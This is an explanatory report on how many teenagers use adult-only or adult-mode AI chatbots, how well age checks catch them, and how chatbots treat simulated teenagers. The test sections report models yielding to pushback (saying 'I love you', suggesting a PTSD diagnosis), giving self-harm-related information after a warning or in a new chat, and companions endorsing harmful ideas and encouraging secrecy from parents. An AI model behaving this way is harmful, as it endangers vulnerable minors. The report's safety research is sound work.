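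The monitoring data have weaknesses. A parent or an older brother may sometimes have been using the phone. Parents entered the ages, and the second paper includes eight users listed as one year old. Families who pay for monitoring are also unusual. Maheux and the other researchers think the extra supervision makes the children in their sample tamer than American children in general, and they note that older teenagers may avoid detection by borrowing a friend's phone. Parents may also buy monitoring because they are already worried about a particular child, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction. The data can show that minors use adult-only apps, but not what percentage do so nationally. Six of the second paper's nine authors work for Aura, which benefits commercially when parents worry about this subject, though nothing in the list of apps looks implausible.

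### Companion apps and adult mode

Companion chatbots worry legislators most, but the data on how many teenagers use them are the weakest. Nine of the 15 companions that Brewster and colleagues reviewed were for adults only, yet the only companion Pew asked about, Character.AI, was then open to teenagers. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, but it defined companions broadly, so this is not the share who use Replika and its rivals.

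A change of terms can quickly turn permitted users into off-label ones. Pew's 9% for Character.AI amounts to roughly two million teenagers, all of whom were allowed on the service when they answered. Less than two months later, the company closed open-ended chat to under-18s. Any of those teenagers who kept chatting by passing as adults became excluded users, though they were using the service as before. Some will have stopped, and others will have moved to the restricted teen version or another app. The surveys were too early or not detailed enough to show how many did each.

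More teenagers may be in ChatGPT's adult mode than on adult-only chatbots, because ChatGPT has so many teenage users. Pew found that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT, or between 12 and 13 million. All of them may use it if their parents agree, but they are in either the teen version or adult mode, and no survey has measured how many are in each. If OpenAI mistook one in twenty for an adult, more than 600,000 teenagers would be in adult mode, about as many as use Claude. The one in twenty is only an illustration, and the real error rate could be lower or much higher.

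### What the companies know

Companies could replace much of this guesswork with data they already have. Several of them now run systems that sort users by age, and such systems produce counts:

- OpenAI presumably knows how many self-declared adults its age-prediction system has classified as minors, and how many of those later passed a face scan.
- Anthropic presumably knows how many people it has turned away from the Claude app as underage, and how many accounts it has closed after an age check.
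- Meta should know how many self-declared adults its software has flagged as likely teenagers.
- Character.AI should know how many under-18 accounts it is keeping out of its sale.

None of the four appears to publish these numbers. The most useful would be the number of self-declared adults whom a company later found to be minors. That would give a minimum for the number of unrecognised teenagers on each service, because it would leave out everyone the system failed to catch. A count of closed accounts would be harder to interpret by itself, because it rises when more teenagers sign up or when the company gets better at finding them.

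Social media companies have disclosed something similar in Australia. Kidscreen's *Aussie kids are easily bypassing social media age limits* reported that Snapchat counted 440,000 users aged 13 to 15 among its 8.3 million monthly users there, and TikTok 200,000 among 10 million. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, warned that the true number of children on social media might be much higher than the platforms' estimates. A chatbot company's estimate of its underage users could also be too low.

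Pollsters could fill part of the gap without help from the companies. Pew could add Replika and two or three other adult-only companions to its list, and ask teenagers who use ChatGPT whether their account has their real date of birth.

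## How well age checks keep teenagers out

No chatbot company appears to have published the share of teenagers its age checks miss. The available evidence is one newspaper figure for ChatGPT, US government tests of software that estimates age from a face, and two sets of experiments in which researchers posed as children. This evidence suggests that asking for a birth date stops only teenagers who answer honestly. Stronger methods can stop most of the others, but they also mistake many adults for minors, especially those under 25.

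### Birth dates and app stores

A self-declared birth date is easy to collect but reveals little about the user, and American law has mostly allowed services to rely on it. In practice, COPPA's actual-knowledge standard lets a service accept a ticked age box without checking it, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*.

A false birth date also affects a child's access years later. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13 to join a service, her account will list her as 18 when she is 15, and a service that relied on the date alone would then give her the adult mode three years early. A parent who notices such a mistake on ChatGPT cannot correct it. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can verify her age, from her own account. She also has the most to gain from leaving the mistake uncorrected.

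Through app-store signals, Apple and Google can tell an app whether a user is old enough without passing on the exact birth date. Apple asks for a birth date when someone sets up a device and expects a parent to be involved if the user is a child. Google uses information it already has about the account holder. The chatbot company never handles a face image or an identity document, and the family enters the age once instead of in every app.

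Apple's and Google's age signals still depend on someone entering the right age. Transformer notes that some children may persuade a parent to enter a false one, and that a second phone gets around both systems. Anthropic is still extending its app-store block to more states. The block covers only the mobile app, so it presumably doesn't affect a 16-year-old using a laptop. An adult whose store account shows the wrong age has to ask Apple or Google to correct it, because Anthropic can't see or change the record. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have disclosed how often its signal is wrong.

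### ChatGPT's age prediction

Behavioural prediction doesn't depend on users telling the truth about their age. OpenAI began introducing it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user talks about.

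When OpenAI moves a flagged account to the teen version, it emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age. Adults appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a government ID instead of a selfie, and in Italy it may ask for both. A user who does nothing stays on the teen version.

OpenAI's age prediction can change as the model receives more information, so the system may later identify a teenager it first missed. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age, which spares adults from having to prove it repeatedly. But if Persona, the verification service, passes a 17-year-old by mistake, her later behaviour will not move her back to the teen version.

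OpenAI has not published an error rate for its age check. The only figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. Sherwood News also carried the figure but relied on the Journal's report. The figure came up in a dispute over a planned "adult mode" with erotic chat, which OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed and which the company postponed indefinitely that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week.

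Taking 12% of 100 million gives 12 million unrecognised minors a week, which is probably too many. The 100 million presumably includes teenagers who gave their real birth date, and OpenAI puts them in the teen version without having to predict their age. If the 12% applied to every American teenager on ChatGPT, about 1.5 million of them would be in adult mode, but that number is probably too high for the same reason. The reports also don't explain how OpenAI measured the 12% or how many adults the system flagged as minors at the same setting. Nobody can judge how good the predictor is without knowing how many adults it flags, because a system that flagged everyone would miss no minors. OpenAI has also had most of a year to improve the predictor.

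Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered ChatGPT accounts as adults and then used them as teenagers might. None of the accounts moved to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The institute, which published the results in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026, belongs to Common Sense Media and takes some of its funding from technology companies.

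The result doesn't show that the predictor misses every teenager, because these were test accounts, and their histories and hours of use may not have looked like a real teenager's. But a plain statement of age should count for more than the time of day. OpenAI lists "general topics" among its signals, and the predictor may not use a single sentence about age, or may give it little weight. The result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise at launch to "default to a safer experience" when it was unsure.

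TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were being put in the teen version and worried that appealing would invade their privacy. Such complaints show that the system mistakes some adults for teenagers, but not how often.

### What a conversation gives away

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of whether chatbots can recognise a child from the conversation and whether they then act on it. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity between December 2025 and January 2026. All five services barred children under 13, except on Gemini's parent-supervised accounts.

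The researchers wrote messages as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling typical of each age. Some messages stated the child's age, birthday or school grade. Others hinted at the age with a maths question from that school year or a television programme popular with children that old. A smaller set of hints suggested a teenager or an adult. A script typed the messages into each chatbot's website, using a new private browser session each time so that nothing carried over from earlier chats.

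In the short experiments, the script sent one message, then a request to guess the user's age, and then a request for a short poem about dogs. The poem request tested whether the chatbot had cut the user off. In the long experiments, the script sent all the hints and then all the direct statements in a single chat, with a request for a guess after each. The team ran everything three times, for a total of 1,050 experiments and 4,890 exchanges. Two researchers labelled a third of the replies by hand. Google's Gemini 3 model labelled the rest, after its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time.

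When the messages stated the child's age, the chatbots put the user under 13 in 93% of guesses in the short experiments and 99% in the long ones. They guessed correctly much less often when the messages only hinted at the age, 19% of the time after one hint and 42% after six hints in the same chat.

These averages combine very different results for younger and older children. After one hint, the chatbots recognised the 5-year-old as a child in half their guesses, but the 11-year-old in only 3%. Even after all six hints, they recognised the 11-year-old as a child in only one run out of 15. Spelling probably explains much of this difference, since the 5-year-old's messages were full of mistakes and the 11-year-old's had none. The 11-year-old's request for a fact about single-celled organisms could also easily have come from a 14-year-old.

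The chatbots did better with teenagers, placing them between 13 and 17 in 78% of guesses from a single hint and 87% in the long chats. Services that want to recognise 16-year-olds may not do as well, because the hints were easy ones, such as a request for help with an Advanced Placement exam or with getting into the varsity soccer team. A 16-year-old who tells a companion chatbot about a break-up gives away much less about their age. Figueira and colleagues included the teenagers only for comparison, not to measure how well chatbots recognise them.

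No chatbot blocked a child in any of the 720 experiments with child users, even after correctly guessing that the user was under 13. In two experiments, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around, but neither mentioned parental consent. In one conversation, ChatGPT was given a birth date in July 2020 and calculated that the user was 5, then changed its answer to 16.

Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance" because the chatbots guessed an age more readily when the hints pointed to a teenager or adult than when they pointed to a child, and because Meta AI often wrote in a childish style long before it would guess that it was talking to a child. The suspicion is reasonable, but the experiments cannot confirm it. The switch from 5 to 16 looks more like an arithmetic error than a policy. A company may also have trained its model not to guess personal characteristics in general,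 and the model that writes the replies may have no way to close a session.

The team's own demonstration is better evidence that the companies could do more. They gave Gemini 3 a hidden instruction to keep estimating the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident the user was under 13. It ended the chat in 59 of 60 short experiments where the child stated an age. It rarely did so after a single hint, ending only six of 72 such chats, all with the 5-year-old. It ended every long chat with a child before the fourth guess.

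The study has limits as evidence about teenagers in adult mode. It tested blocking only for children under 13, and every session was logged out, so the companies had no account history to use. It also ended around the time OpenAI introduced age prediction, and before the other changes of 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test suggests that one of the study's main findings still held for ChatGPT in October, since a user could state her age and stay in adult mode.

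### Why catching more teenagers means flagging more adults

An age predictor produces something like a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be to flag an account. This choice matters a lot because most users are adults.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts registered as adult, and 5% of them belong to minors. An age predictor that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would catch 45,000 minors and miss 5,000. It would also flag 47,500 of the 950,000 adults, so just over half of the flagged accounts would belong to adults.

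The table shows what happens if the company moves the threshold. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: flags few accounts | 70% | 1% | 15,000 | 9,500 | 21% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 5,000 | 47,500 | 51% |
| Low: flags many accounts | 98% | 15% | 1,000 | 142,500 | 74% |

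The lower thresholds in the table catch more minors but also flag more adults. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one flags about four more adults for each extra minor caught, and moving from the middle to the low one flags about 24 more.

The result also depends on what share of users are minors. If minors held 20% of the accounts, the middle setting would catch 180,000 minors and flag 40,000 adults, so adults would make up only 18% of those flagged. The same predictor would therefore cause fewer complaints per teenager caught on a companion app with many teenage users than on a general assistant used mostly for work.

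A company can reasonably set a lower threshold for flagging users as minors if a mistaken flag causes adults less trouble. An adult whom OpenAI flags by mistake can keep using ChatGPT with some content filtered out, and may not mind much. An adult whom Anthropic flags loses access to Claude until she proves her age. If the two companies had equally good predictors, OpenAI could therefore flag more doubtful cases, and would catch more teenagers with its teen version than Anthropic would with its ban.

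### Estimating age from a face

Both companies send the people they flag to an outside firm that can estimate age from a selfie. Such software has been publicly tested much more thoroughly than the chatbot companies' predictors, thanks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested it on millions of photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. NIST is still running the evaluation, and the August 2025 edition covers software from 20 developers.

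The usual measure of accuracy for age-estimation software is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated age and the real one. For people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office photographs, this error ranged from 2.2 years for the best software to 5.9 for the worst. One of the latest entries from Yoti, the company Anthropic uses, had an error of 3.3 years. On border photographs, which officials take with a webcam in poorer conditions, its error rose to 4.3 years.

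Software that misjudges age by an average of two or three years can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services can allow for this by setting the pass mark well above the legal age. Under a rule called Challenge 25, the software passes people who look 25 or older and sends everyone else to another check, such as an identity document. The table shows the share who passed at that mark, by real age, for three of the programs NIST tested. NIST averaged the figures across both sexes and six regions of birth.

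| Real age | Idemia (lowest rate at 17) | Yoti | Hangzhuo AIlu (highest rate at 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

With the better software, few 17-year-olds and hardly any 14-year-olds pass a selfie check. But most 18-year-olds, who are entitled to pass, fail it too. More than 90% of them fail with Yoti's software, and 97% with Idemia's, so they usually have to show a passport as well.

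Raising the pass mark keeps out more teenagers but sends more adults to a further check. With software from another developer, Cognitec, raising it from 25 to 28 cut the share of 17-year-olds who passed from 2.7% to 0.6%, but increased the share of adults who needed a further check from 13.9% to 20.2%. The adult figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, so they would be higher on a service whose adult users are mostly young.

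Age checks wrongly pass some groups of teenagers more often than others. With Yoti's software and a pass mark of 25, about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia passed, compared with 2% of boys. The figures were 11% and 1% for East Africa, and 5% and under 1% for Eastern Europe. Some of these figures are uncertain by several percentage points because the samples were small, but most of the programs passed more girls than boys. A check like this would leave more 17-year-old girls than boys in adult mode.

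The software has improved since that edition. In January 2026, Yoti's chief executive highlighted an average error of 1.71 years for its newest version, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. That figure is for white men aged 18 to 30, who are probably among the easier cases, since the earlier version seldom passed boys from Eastern Europe. In February, another developer, ROC, had a more telling result with its new software, an average error of 2.9 years for West African women. This was the lowest of any entry for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

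Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by 15 May, Dermalog's software had the lowest false positive rate in NIST's Challenge 25 results, at 1.7%. The table above gives 1.9% for Idemia's software, but the two rates may not be comparable because the article doesn't give the ages its figure covers.

All these tests used still photographs taken by officials. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test live sessions in which people can try again, or the effects of make-up, disguise or attempts to fool the camera. A 16-year-old at home can try all of these more easily than someone having a visa photograph taken, so minors probably pass more often in practice than in these tests. NIST also tested prototypes, which may differ from the products that chatbot companies use. Persona was not among the developers in the August 2025 edition, and neither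 OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a pass mark on its help pages.

### Identity documents

An identity document is the strongest of the common methods because it shows exactly when someone turns 18. When a ChatGPT user uploads one, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with a selfie, which guards against a teenager using an older sister's licence.

A document check depends on software that can tell a real document from a fake. The US Department of Homeland Security tested such software in 2025, and most of it did very badly, according to a summary published alongside Biometric Update's report on ROC. The test covered documents in general, so it doesn't show how many teenagers try to pass a chatbot's check with a fake one. Many would probably give up when asked for a document. No chatbot company appears to have published how many minors get through with fake documents.

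Before its social media ban took effect, Australia commissioned a broad trial of all these methods, the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The trial found in 2025 that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, though no single method suited every service. That finding was about what the technology can do, and most of the under-16s who had been active on the regulated platforms kept some access after the ban. Platforms can evidently have workable methods available and still fail to remove many underage users.

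### How Claude removes a suspected minor

Anthropic combines several of these methods. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* sets out the following sequence:

1. The user confirms at sign-up that she is at least 18.
2. Anthropic's systems look for signs that a user may be a minor.
3. If they find such signs, Anthropic disables the account and emails the user a link to Yoti.
4. The user chooses a selfie, a photograph of an identity document, or proof of being over 18 from Yoti's own identity app.
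5. Yoti tells Anthropic only whether she passed. If she did, Anthropic restores the account.

The second stage matters most for an unrecognised teenager, and it is also the stage we know least about. Anthropic doesn't list the signs on that page or disclose how many minors its systems miss. Yoti's check, however good, has no effect on a 16-year-old whose conversations never raise suspicion. Checking everyone at sign-up would avoid this weakness, but every adult would also have to go through the check.

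The NIST figures give a rough idea of how many of the minors Anthropic flags would get their accounts back. Suppose the 45,000 minors caught at the middle threshold in the example above all tried Yoti's selfie check with a pass mark of 25. About 3,000 would pass if they were all 17, and about 450 if they were all 14. The predictor missed 5,000 minors in the first place, so the face check lets through fewer teenagers than the predictor does, and most of those it lets through are nearly adults. Improving the predictor would therefore do more good than improving the face check, particularly for younger teenagers.

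### Privacy and the adults who cannot prove their age

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Transformer, "There's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive." Stored face images and passports attract hackers, who could use them for fraud or blackmail. Companies could also use the data for advertising, and governments could use it for surveillance. The risk is greater with chatbots than with most websites, because people ask them about illness, sex, debt and trouble with the law. Adults who might ask such questions anonymously may not ask them if the company can connect their account to their passport.

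Companies reply first that they delete the images and documents users submit. Yoti deletes them as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age, but not the image. Both arrangements are far better than a chatbot company keeping copies of passports, though Anthropic's shares less information. Users still have to trust that the deletion happens. Independent audits help, and New York's attorney general has issued rules requiring annual audits of age-verification tools' accuracy and data handling.

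Checking age on the user's own device avoids much of the privacy problem because the image never leaves the device. The Swiss company Privately makes an age-estimation program of under 20 megabytes that can run entirely in a web browser. The program came in the top 20 in one of NIST's rankings in January 2026, according to Biometric Update, so this kind of privacy no longer requires giving up accuracy. However, an 18-year-old who looks 18 will still need to show a document.

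With a reusable token, a user would prove her age once, and her device would then tell each service only that she is over 18. Biometric Update reported that Persona and two other verification companies have joined OpenAge, a scheme of this kind that launched in November 2025. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can protect her privacy further by letting her prove that she is over 18 without revealing anything else.

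Alexis Hancock, also of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, prefers zero-knowledge proofs to the alternatives but points to a gap in the rules around them. If someone proves they are under 18 one week and over 18 the next, the verifier learns roughly when their birthday is, and Hancock sees nothing to stop it from adding that to a profile. Her objection is a good reason to regulate verifiers but a weaker one to reject the technology, since a law could forbid verifiers to keep or combine such records.

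Behavioural prediction also intrudes on privacy, although most users never notice it. To find minors, OpenAI has to analyse the habits and topics of adults as well. Adults can stop this analysis only by verifying their age with Persona, where that option is available, which means handing over a selfie or a document. OpenAI also provides an address for objections to the use of data for age prediction.

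The exclusion problem is harder to solve with better engineering. About 2.6 million Americans have no government ID and 34.5 million have none that is up to date, according to University of Maryland research cited by Transformer. They are disproportionately young people and people of colour. Face estimation also turns away young adults most often, so the people who most need ID as a fallback are the least likely to have it. An 18-year-old without valid ID could lose access to Claude altogether, while on ChatGPT she would be limited to the teen version.

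The strength of the privacy and exclusion objections depends on how many people a law makes companies check and what happens to those who fail. Checking only the accounts that an age predictor flags spares most adults but misses teenagers who behave like adults. From January, New York's law treats every unchecked user as a possible minor. That should catch nearly every teenager who merely typed a false birth date, but adults who can't or won't prove their age get a chatbot with fewer features.

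## What tests with simulated teenagers have found

Language models treat a simulated teenager much better when a hidden instruction tells them the user's age, but they don't get that instruction when a teenager goes unrecognised. SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, tested 18 models and found that they failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria without the instruction and 24.9% with it. Tests of finished products have also found that companion chatbots handle a teenager in crisis far worse than general assistants do.

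Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated-teen tests, in which an adult researcher or a language model plays a teenager. Researchers use these tests because they can't reasonably ask real 14-year-olds to tell a chatbot that they are suicidal, and outsiders can't normally see real teenagers' conversations.

### How researchers build such a test

A simulated-teen test needs a scenario, someone to play the teenager, a rubric and a judge. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually elaborate example. Twelve American clinicians helped to write and review its 106 scenarios. For each one, a clinician recorded the teenager's age and circumstances, who was available to help, an opening message, facts that might come out later, and what a safe response should include.

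OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then played the teenager, with instructions to text in short, casual messages. It wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, for up to 20 exchanges. At certain points the researchers' software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. For example, she might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios and let the researchers see what difference the teenager's behaviour made when everything before it was the same.

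The rubric has 22 criteria. Fourteen concern urgent dangers such as suicide, self-harm, abuse and eating disorders. Six concern medical limits, such as not diagnosing an illness. The last two bar the chatbot from entering a romantic or sexual relationship with the user and from encouraging emotional dependence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged each transcript once per criterion, deciding whether the criterion applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had passed, partly passed or failed.

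Mock and colleagues ran the scenarios under two conditions, for a total of 32,555 conversations. In the first condition, the model received only the conversation. In the second, it also received a teen-aware prompt, a hidden instruction that gives the user's age as 13 to 17 and describes how the model should behave with a user that age. The researchers based their prompt on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles.

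### What difference it makes to know the age

In the condition without a prompt, the model is not told that the user is a minor, so this is the nearest available measure of how chatbots respond to teenagers whose age they have not detected. It is only an approximation because ChatGPT, Claude and the other consumer apps add their own hidden instructions and filters, which SAFE-Teen did not include.

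A teenager having a single conversation would run into fewer failures than the 43.3% suggests. Mock and colleagues tested each scenario in several versions, with ordinary variations in the teenager's behaviour, and recorded a failure if the chatbot failed a criterion in any of them. A model that mishandled one version out of nine therefore scored the same as a model that mishandled all nine. Failure rates within single versions were much lower. In conversations where the chatbot had offered outside help, models without the prompt failed 19.9% of criteria when the teenager accepted and 23.7% when she declined. Those may be the better conversations, since the chatbot had at least offered help.

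The prompt helped most with behaviour it explicitly forbade. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, on romantic or sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%, and on help with substance misuse from 56% to 22%. Many of those responses improved only from a fail to a partial pass. On emotional dependence, partial passes rose from 42% to 67%, so full passes rose from about 4% to about 18%.

The instruction to put safety first made no difference to how the models handled indirect suicide risk, where a teenager shows warning signs without mentioning suicide. They failed that criterion 52% of the time with or without it. Failures to respond properly to recent self-harm stayed close to 75%. For these two dangers, recognising more teenagers would achieve little unless the company did more than add a prompt like this one.

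The rates vary as much between models as they do with the prompt. The rates in this table combine the counts that Mock and colleagues give for each model.

| Model | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.4% | 17.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (extra-high reasoning) | 28.9% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.5% | 13.9% |
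| Muse Spark 1.3 (minimal reasoning) | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.4% | 35.5% |

Without the prompt about the user's age, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate of the 18 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest. GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often without the prompt than 15 of the other 17 models did with it. A teenager could therefore be safer on a service that hasn't identified them as a teenager than on another that has. Failure rates also depended on the amount of reasoning. Muse Spark 1.3 failed 40.1% of criteria when it reasoned very little and 28.9% when it reasoned at length, and teenagers on free plans may well get the cheaper setting with little reasoning.

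Suppose a service recognises a share *s* of its teenagers and gives them the teen-aware prompt. If recognised and unrecognised teenagers have similar conversations, these results imply an average failure rate, in per cent, of 43.3(1 − *s*) + 24.9*s*, or 43.3 − 18.4*s*. At *s* = 0.8 the rate is 28.6%, and about 70% of the failures would happen to teenagers the service had already recognised. Recognising the remaining fifth would therefore lower the rate by only another 3.7 points.

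The 18.4 figure is an average across models that differ widely. The gap between the two conditions is about 4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 27 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so age checks matter much more when a model performs poorly by default. The calculation doesn't apply to Claude, because Anthropic removes users it recognises as teenagers.

Two other research teams also found that models behave better when given the user's age. KORA, a public benchmark of AI safety for children, tested 32 models in spring 2026. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin reported that the models failed nearly half the scenarios on average. Scores rose by an average of 26 points when a prompt gave the child's age. That average seems inconsistent with the gains Herlin lists by type of risk, which range from 8 to 27 points, but every model improved. The models did especially badly on emotional attachment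 and mental health, with average scores of 27% and 28%.

The other study, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), tested 13 models on 500 questions that a 7- to 11-year-old might ask. Each question was put in three forms: with no sign of the user's age, with wording that suggested a child, and with an instruction that gave the age range. On a five-point scale, the hints raised the average score by 0.89 points and the instruction raised it by 1.67, so hints alone gave about half the benefit. An unrecognised child may therefore get some of the protection meant for children by sounding like one. An unrecognised 16-year-old would probably get less, because she sounds more like an adult.

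### What happens when the teenager pushes back

Chatbots often respond well at first but give in to pressure later in the conversation. In one SAFE-Teen conversation, a 14-year-old who had talked to the chatbot every night for ten months asked it to say "I love you". GPT-5.6 Luna explained that it had no feelings and suggested telling someone trustworthy about the nightly talks. When the teenager kept asking, it wrote the words as make-believe, then in quotation marks, and finally on their own. In another conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether they had post-traumatic stress disorder. It first said that nobody could diagnose that from a chat. After the teenager complained of being sent away, it said that the disorder was likely. Neither model had the teen-aware prompt.

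Mock and colleagues measured this effect by comparing copies of the same conversation. Without the prompt, a teenager's pushback raised failures by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. With the prompt, the increase fell to 4.0 points on substance misuse but only to 9.9 on mental-health diagnosis. Models given the prompt seem more likely to keep refusing help with drugs than to keep refusing to diagnose a distressed teenager.

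The simulated teenager's refusal of outside support had a narrower effect. It raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. A chatbot that hasn't recognised a teenager is therefore more likely to accept being their only confidant when they say "I don't want to tell anyone".

Some models save the reasoning they write before each reply, which may help explain why they fail. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation required, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned everything required. The cases in that last group may have been easier, and the saved text may leave out some of what shaped the reply. In the few cases where the reasoning identified a risk but deliberately left out a step, the reason was almost always that the teenager had refused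 help. Clinicians would expect a chatbot to keep encouraging a suicidal 15-year-old to get help after a first refusal.

### Claude, tested as a teenager would find it

Researchers rarely test an adult-only system as a teenager would use it. The fullest example is the review of Claude in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Between January and 25 February 2026, its testers used accounts with false stated ages and behaved as users aged 13 to 17. They tested the website and the mobile app on free and paid plans, so the review, unlike SAFE-Teen, covers the product a teenager would use.

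Claude did well within a single conversation. When a tester described signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, it showed a panel for calling or texting the 988 crisis line and did not let the tester change the subject. When a tester described symptoms of psychosis and refused help, it held its position. When a tester called it a close friend, it said it could not be one and asked who else might be.

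Much of this protection disappeared when the tester opened a new chat. Claude refused to give information about harmful substances to a tester who showed signs of suicidal thinking, but gave it in a new chat, even with its memory feature on. Claude also often asked testers their age before discussing sensitive subjects, and assumed they were teenagers if they avoided the question, but a user it had taken for a minor in one chat had no special restrictions in the next. A teenager in trouble may start a new chat every evening without meaning to evade a safeguard.

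Claude also sometimes gave information right after warning about it. When asked how to hide scars, it explained how and only then asked whether they came from self-harm. A fictional setting could lead it to write material that it otherwise refused to write.

The finding most relevant to underage use is that Claude kept talking to testers despite good reason to think they were teenagers. Common Sense Media argues that the responsible response is to refuse to engage or end the chat. That is debatable when the teenager is in crisis, because ending the chat would also remove the panel showing the 988 crisis line. Anthropic now disables accounts when its systems detect signs that the user is a minor, and the Claude models tested are several versions old. The result might therefore be different today, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test.

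Common Sense Media rated Claude's overall risk "moderate" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental-health advice or emotional support. An earlier review by Common Sense Media (2025) looked only at mental-health support from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and rated that use "unacceptable". The moderate rating covers homework and general questions as well as the conversations that cause most concern. ChatGPT for Teens got an "unacceptable" rating in October (Song, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). These ratings give some reason to doubt that a teen version is always safer than an adult one, though the two reviews took place months apart and covered products with different features.

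Common Sense Media called Claude's boundaries around emotional attachment "clear and consistent", but SAFE-Teen's results were less favorable. Without the teen-aware prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 37.0% of the criteria on relationships with the user and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 25.3%. This may be partly because SAFE-Teen tested newer models without the consumer app's instructions, and one bad version of a scenario was enough for a failure. Its simulator may also have been more persistent than human testers, who tire and have a list to get through. Common Sense Media gives no failure rates for Claude, so we can't tell how much the two sets of results disagree.

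### Companion chatbots and other finished products

Brewster and colleagues made the most direct comparison between companion chatbots and general assistants. One investigator posed as adolescents in three emergencies with each of 25 chatbots. The emergencies involved suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

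| Share of conversations in which the chatbot's response was or did the following | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The companions did worse even on empathy, which their makers advertise. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, although each chatbot was tested on each emergency only once. The conversations date from the first half of 2025.

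Brewster and colleagues did not report results for adult-only chatbots separately, but their figures show that these products responded appropriately in at most 37% of conversations. Nine of the 15 companions were adult-only, and they accounted for 27 conversations. Only ten companion conversations in the whole study were appropriate, and some of those may have been with the other six companions. A teenager who got past the age limit on an adult-only companion during an emergency would probably have received a poor response.

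Other researchers had reached similar conclusions about companions that year. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten therapy and companion bots with fictional adolescents who proposed harmful ideas, such as cutting off all human contact for a month. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. In April, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) judged Character.AI, Nomi and Replika unacceptably risky for anyone under 18. Adult researchers working with ParentsTogether Action (2025) used children's accounts to spend 50 hours talking to chatbots on Character.AI, which was then still open to 13-year-olds. Some of the chatbots encouraged them to keep relationships secret from their parents.

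More recent work suggests that a medical purpose doesn't make an app safe. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and concludes that the apps are often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini. Apps that involved licensed human professionals did better.

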